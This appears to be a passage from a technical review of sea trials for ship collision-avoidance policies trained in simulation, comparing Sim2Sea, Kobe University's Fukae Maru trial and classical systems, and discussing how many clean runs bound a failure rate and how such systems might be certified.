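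Cui and colleagues also ran each policy on the layout it was trained on, using the best one saved for each map after 300 training episodes on the coastline and 500 in the harbour. The trial therefore tested whether the policies could handle a real vessel and a real sea, but not a new layout. A new layout can be enough to make a policy fail, as Meyer and colleagues found when theirs got lost among simulated islands. Because the obstacles were virtual, an unfamiliar harbour would have been no more dangerous to test than a familiar one.

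### Three policies on the water

Cui and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions on both maps. The full system followed a smooth track to the goal without colliding. A policy trained without domain randomisation followed a rapidly oscillating path. A policy that received only the latest observation manoeuvred erratically and collided.

Cui and colleagues attribute the oscillations to a policy that had adapted too closely to the simulator's idealised motion. This is plausible, but Sim2Sea randomises the current, the observations and the transmission of commands, and the reduced version lacked all three, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered. The Kingfisher wove from side to side because its simulator left out a limit on the thrusters, and a delay in the larger vessel's jets could have a similar effect. Cui and colleagues recorded time-stamped logs that might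 show whether the larger vessel's heading lagged behind the commands, but they published only the tracks.

The policy without history also used a simpler network, so the missing observations may not explain the whole difference. Still, one would expect this result from a policy that cannot tell a current from leftover momentum, because it will often correct for the wrong one.

Cui and colleagues do not state what this policy hit. The coastline and static obstacles were virtual, and they mention no accident with a real ship, so the collisions were almost certainly overlaps between the vessel's recorded position and an obstacle on the map. For the full system, "collision-free" must then mean that there were no such overlaps, at least for fixed obstacles. They do not report how many real ships came near or how close they passed, so it is unknown how severely the full system was tested against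 real ships.

The policy without history collided even though the mask was active, so Cui and colleagues credit the mask with only partial protection. But they ran no policy on board without the mask, so the trials don't show whether the full system would have done just as well without it or hit the breakwater.

The trial is thus evidence that domain randomisation and observation history help transfer, but it did not directly measure what the mask contributed. This weakness is common in the field. *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* notes that most studies compare a complete hybrid system with plain reinforcement learning, which leaves the contribution of each safety component unclear.

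A run without the mask would be easy to arrange because the obstacles are virtual. Even without a new run, the existing logs might show what the mask did, if they include the policy's scores. If the program always takes the most probable heading, the mask changes the vessel's track only when it blocks the policy's first choice. Counting those moments would show how often the mask intervened, and the vessel's position at each one would show whether it was near an obstacle.

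### How many clean runs are enough

Cui and colleagues do not report the number of runs, the success rate, passing distances, the sea state or how often the operator took over. Without a count of takeovers, readers cannot tell whether a collision-free record includes runs in which the operator prevented a collision. They also give no sea-trial value for any quantity they measured in simulation, such as success rate or time to the goal, so nobody can calculate a sim-to-real gap from the paper.

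The number of runs matters most, because it limits what even a perfect record can prove. Suppose a policy fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

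Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The last column below assumes that each run takes 343 seconds, which is the full system's average on the harbour map in simulation if each step lasts one second.

| Runs without a failure | Rule of three | Exact limit on the failure rate | Sailing time |
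|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Does not apply | 78% | 11 minutes |
| 21 | 14% | 13% | 2 hours |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 29 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 286 hours |

The first row may apply to Sim2Sea. Cui and colleagues publish one plot for each policy on each map. If each plot shows the only run, the full system sailed twice, and two successes don't rule out a policy that fails more than three times out of four.

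A single failure weakens the result considerably. With one failure in 30 runs, the limit rises from 9.5 to about 15 per cent.

The runs also have to be independent, but runs at sea seldom are. Thirty runs in one afternoon share the same wind, tide and traffic. If the policy fails only in a swell and there is none that day, all thirty will succeed, and the 10 per cent limit will apply only to days like that one. Engineers who change the policy partway through a trial have to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

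How low the limit on the failure rate must be depends on how often the vessel sails. A boat that enters harbour ten times a day and fails once in a thousand entries will fail about once every 100 days. Nobody would accept that rate of collisions from a ferry, yet showing that a policy is that reliable takes 3,000 runs without a failure. A simulator can easily produce thousands of runs, but the resulting limit applies only to the simulated vessel.

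### An earlier trial in Osaka Bay

Cui and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the "first successful trial of its kind on a vessel of this scale". More than five years before their paper appeared, a Japanese team had put a learned collision-avoidance policy on a larger ship, Kobe University's training vessel Fukae Maru. The fullest account is the university's *人工知能をコア技術とする内航船の操船支援システム開発* (2021), a report to Japan's transport ministry on an AI steering aid for coastal ships. Its simulated encounters represent the own ship as 50 metres long, and a ship of that length displaces hundreds of tons.

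The policy used *deep Q-learning*, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of each available action and the program takes the action with the highest estimate. The three actions were going straight, turning left and turning right. The network's input was a greyscale image of the surrounding 15-nautical-mile square, which showed the other ships and an inner and an outer safety zone around the own ship. Training used reward shaping and no action mask. The program lost points when another ship entered the outer zone and more points when one entered the inner zone.

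The Kobe University team sized these zones for the largest ship likely to sail in Osaka Bay, based on a year of AIS data. Zones sized for Fukae Maru would have been smaller, but the team wanted the policy to turn early enough not to alarm other crews. The team chose the simple Nomoto model for the ship's own motion because a standard zigzag trial supplies all the coefficients. Each training episode had a different number of target ships, with random speeds and courses.

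Before going to sea, the team tested the policy in 24 simulated scenarios. A scoring tool deducted one point for each moment in a "caution" region and two for each moment in a "danger" region, then scaled the total so that 0 was perfect and −200 the worst. The policy scored 0 in 13 scenarios. It could not change speed, and its lowest score, −67, came in a crossing encounter where, according to Kobe University, a ship can hardly keep clear without slowing down or turning in a circle.

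Four captains and a chief officer watched the policy steer in a full bridge simulator. They found its timing reasonable, but it turned a little at first and then further as the other ship came closer. A human officer makes one large turn early and eases back once the ships are clear. The other crew has to notice the turn, and a small one is easy to miss. The officers also thought the policy needed improvement when its ship was the stand-on vessel.

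The simulator tests exposed two faults that the team addressed before the sea trial. The policy sometimes risked turning to port for a ship crossing from starboard, against the rules, and the team corrected this by changing the training environment. The policy also tended to swing right and then left again, which the team reduced by changing the reward and the connection to the autopilot.

The sea trial took place from 8 to 10 December 2020 and covered 21 encounters. For each encounter, the team chose a ship to avoid and entered a destination. The policy then sent headings to the autopilot until the ship had passed the target and turned back towards its destination. The surrounding merchant ships, working fishing boats and buoys were real. NYK (2020), the shipping group whose subsidiaries took part, confirms in a press release that the system used both radar and AIS, so it could respond to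 a boat that was not broadcasting on AIS. The system did not match radar targets with AIS targets. A ship detected by both would presumably appear twice in almost the same place, which does little harm when the policy only has to keep ships out of a zone.

The captain could return to hand steering by turning one switch. The team sailed only in winds of up to 10 metres a second, waves of up to 2 metres and visibility of at least 2 miles, and only when the captain or officer in charge judged the traffic suitable. If the ship needed to slow down, the crew took over.

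According to Kobe University, the policy turned in time to avoid the other ships and returned to its original course when traffic allowed. The results were broadly similar to those in the simulator, even though sensor data reached the policy late, the rudder responded late, and small autopilot corrections made the heading wander. If all 21 encounters passed without help, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13 per cent. The report gives no count of takeovers, so that limit is uncertain.

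The officers who assessed the sea trial thought the policy generally left at least as much room as a human would. But in complicated traffic they could not tell what it would do next, and they had to watch it until the ship was back on course. One of the project's aims was to reduce the crew's workload, and an aid that needs constant watching does not do that.

Sim2Sea's claim to be first is therefore too broad. Fukae Maru was far heavier than 17 tons, sailed in congested water and followed a policy trained in simulation. Osaka Prefecture University's *人工知能をコア技術とする内航船の操船支援システム開発*, a one-page summary of the same project, also claims a first, for automatic navigation using headings from an AI. Sim2Sea may still be the first such trial on an unmanned craft, or the first with harbour walls as well as ships to avoid.

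It is unclear whether the Japanese trial was zero-shot. Kobe University describes training only in simulation, but its plan included preliminary tests at sea, and the report does not mention whether the team adjusted the policy after them.

### Other learned controllers on real ships

Hashimoto, who led the Osaka Bay project, later tested learned controllers for other tasks. *海洋底探査を加速する自律操船AIの開発と実海域探査での実証* (Hashimoto, 2023) reports on steering for seabed surveys, where a ship must follow straight lines precisely and hold its position over a fixed point.

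The line-following policy produced rudder angles for the research vessel Taka-maru. The ship had no input for outside commands, so a screen displayed each angle and a crew member steered by hand. The ship followed the line accurately, but the commanded angle fluctuated rapidly, and large turns to port and starboard differed without good reason. Hashimoto changed the network to guarantee symmetry between port and starboard and added training penalties for large or abrupt commands. In a second trial, the amount of steering fell to about 8 per cent of its earlier level, with no visible loss of accuracy.

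Hashimoto removed the trembling by penalising it directly, which offers another way to deal with oscillations like those of the Sim2Sea policy trained without randomisation. Cui and colleagues instead vary the training conditions. A trial of both methods on the same boat would show whether randomisation does more than a smoothness penalty.

Holding position went worse. The policy had trained in simulation with a new wind speed and direction for every episode, but it held a model ship in a tank less well than the simulation had predicted. It did worse still on the full-size ship, which faced waves and tidal currents as well as wind. Hashimoto suspects errors in the ship's motion model. If so, randomising the wind did not prepare the policy for those errors, just as randomising thruster strength did not prepare the Kingfisher for a thruster that responded late. The policy clearly improved after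 about a day of further training on the model ship, but with that training the transfer is no longer zero-shot.

A berthing policy did transfer to a real ship. Its inputs included earlier rudder and engine commands, which is consistent with Sim2Sea's evidence that observation history helps. A separate program adjusted the planned route when wind pushed the ship off it, so the policy did not have to handle every error alone. For collision avoidance, Hashimoto tested a newer policy only against recordings of the ships that Fukae Maru had met in Osaka Bay, a weaker test than the 2020 trial.

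*A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* also cites a learned method by Lou and colleagues that was tested in field experiments. The method produces continuous steering commands and predicts how other ships will move.

### Learned and classical systems

Many trials of autonomous ships involve no learned collision avoidance, even when the publicity mentions AI. They may show that a ship can steer itself safely, but they don't show whether a policy trained in simulation works at sea.

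When NYK (2018) announced the project that led to the Fukae Maru trial, it described the two approaches as separate parts. One was to develop a program with deep reinforcement learning, and the other was to put the experience of ship's officers into a geometric model.

*MOL Testing Autonomous Collision Avoidance Tech* (Schuler, 2020) reports tests by Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL), another Japanese shipping company, in Tokyo Bay on the training ship Shioji Maru. The program calculated the areas where other ships were likely to get in the way, called obstacle zones by target, and proposed a route around them. Freight News lists deep reinforcement learning among the methods that MOL intended to use. But the reported ability to estimate these zones and suggest routes does not establish that a learned policy controlled the ship.

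Obstacle zones are also the basis of a system that K Line tried on a 1,600-kilometre round trip between the Japanese ports of Hitachi and Kushiro. According to The Nippon Foundation, which runs Japan's main programme for autonomous ships, the system proposes up to two routes that avoid the other ship and return to the original course within an hour. The operator remains in charge of the ship.

Mitsubishi Shipbuilding's *事業内容詳細 1年目報告書* (2021) describes a system that steers by itself. It calculates the closest point of approach for every nearby ship and treats a ship as a danger when both the distance and the time fall below set limits. It then generates a new route and sends commands to the ship's controls. Mitsubishi Shipbuilding (2022) reports an unmanned-navigation demonstration with this system aboard the new car ferry Soleil, between Shinmoji and the Iyo Sea.

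| Vessel | How the program avoids ships | Who or what steers |
|---|---|---|
| 17-ton vessel, Cui and colleagues | Learned policy with a mask | Policy, through a PID controller |
| Fukae Maru, Kobe University | Learned policy | Policy, through the autopilot |
| Shioji Maru, MOL | Obstacle zones, with learning as a stated aim | Program suggests routes |
| K Line ship | Obstacle zones | Operator, with suggested routes |
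| Soleil, Mitsubishi Shipbuilding | Limits on closest approach | Program, through the ship's controls |

Running a classical system and a learned policy on the same vessel in the same encounters would be more informative than comparing these trials. Sim2Sea's simulated tests included a velocity-obstacle controller, but its sea trial did not.

### Independent test scenarios

In all of these trials, the developers helped choose the encounters. An outside laboratory can give every system the same encounters and score the results the same way. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) reported on such a campaign at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Robosys's navigation software went through 55 benchmark scenarios from DNV, a Norwegian organisation that certifies ships.

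The simulated scenarios include head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more ships, and test whether the vessel resumes its mission afterwards. MARIN also used simulation to test the software in dense traffic based on AIS records, among fishing vessels, near the shore and in randomly generated encounters.

The article reads like the company's own account and includes none of the scores MARIN obtained. Its headline says "validates", but the text says the testbed will be able to validate such systems "once mature". The article also doesn't state whether a learned policy makes the software's decisions. The campaign is therefore better evidence that a common test now exists than that this software passed it.

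A perfect result on the 55 scenarios would also be limited evidence of how often the software fails at sea. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 5.5 per cent only if the tests were a random sample of the encounters a ship will meet. Experts picked these scenarios to cover the main types of encounter, including difficult ones, so the share of failures among them could be higher or lower than in ordinary traffic. Developers who know the scenarios in advance can also tune their software to them. The rule of three fits the randomly generated encounters better, provided they resemble real traffic.

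Scoring is a separate problem, because a manoeuvre can avoid a collision and still frighten the other crew. 國分, in *衝突・座礁回避機能（プランナー）の評価手法*, explains how the Japan Ship Technology Research Association assessed collision-avoidance programs for the Nippon Foundation's MEGURI2040 programme. Each program had to avoid each individual ship safely and not endanger the crewed ships around it. Veteran officers judged both points by watching animations of the simulated results. When an animation was not clear enough, they reviewed the encounter from the bridge of a ship simulator.

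國分 expects software to take over judging single-ship encounters once there are enough expert verdicts, and busier traffic later. Until then, the result depends partly on which officers sit on the panel. The officers who found Fukae Maru's gradual turns unnatural might have scored them lower than the team's own tool did, because that tool measured only distance and the change in bearing.

### Evidence for approval

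For the Osaka Bay trial, Kobe University and its partners consulted the transport ministry, the coast guard and a ship-certification body. They showed officials simulated encounters and a test plan, and agreed emergency procedures with the regional coast guard.

They also carried out a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers check how equipment can fail and what happens next. With the policy in control, they tested how the ship's system would respond to a broken device or a lost signal, and whether it would warn the operator. Several rounds of tests uncovered design faults, which they fixed before the trial. This analysis is useful for finding faults in the computers and cables between the sensors and the rudder, but it does not cover a policy that chooses a dangerous heading while all the equipment is working.

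Approval can also rest on a system's design rather than its performance. ClassNK, Japan's ship-certification society, gave K Line's route-suggesting system an approval in principle after reviewing its conceptual design against guidelines for automated ships, according to The Nippon Foundation. Such an approval means the concept meets the guidelines, but it does not include a measured failure rate.

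*自動離着桟アルゴリズムの評価手順書*, a proposed Japanese guide to certifying autonomous ships, would require evidence of performance and sets out simulated tests for collision avoidance and berthing. The berthing simulations would have to confirm that the ship stays close enough to its planned route and speed and comes to rest as intended. Some provisions are in square brackets because they might change with discussions on the MASS Code, the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships.

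When a policy is certified in simulation, safety depends partly on the simulator's accuracy. The Kingfisher policy trained without the thruster limit would have performed better in a test simulator that also lacked the limit than it did on the water. A certifying body could guard against this by asking for matched runs on the real vessel and requiring the simulator to reproduce their tracks before accepting thousands of simulated encounters as evidence.
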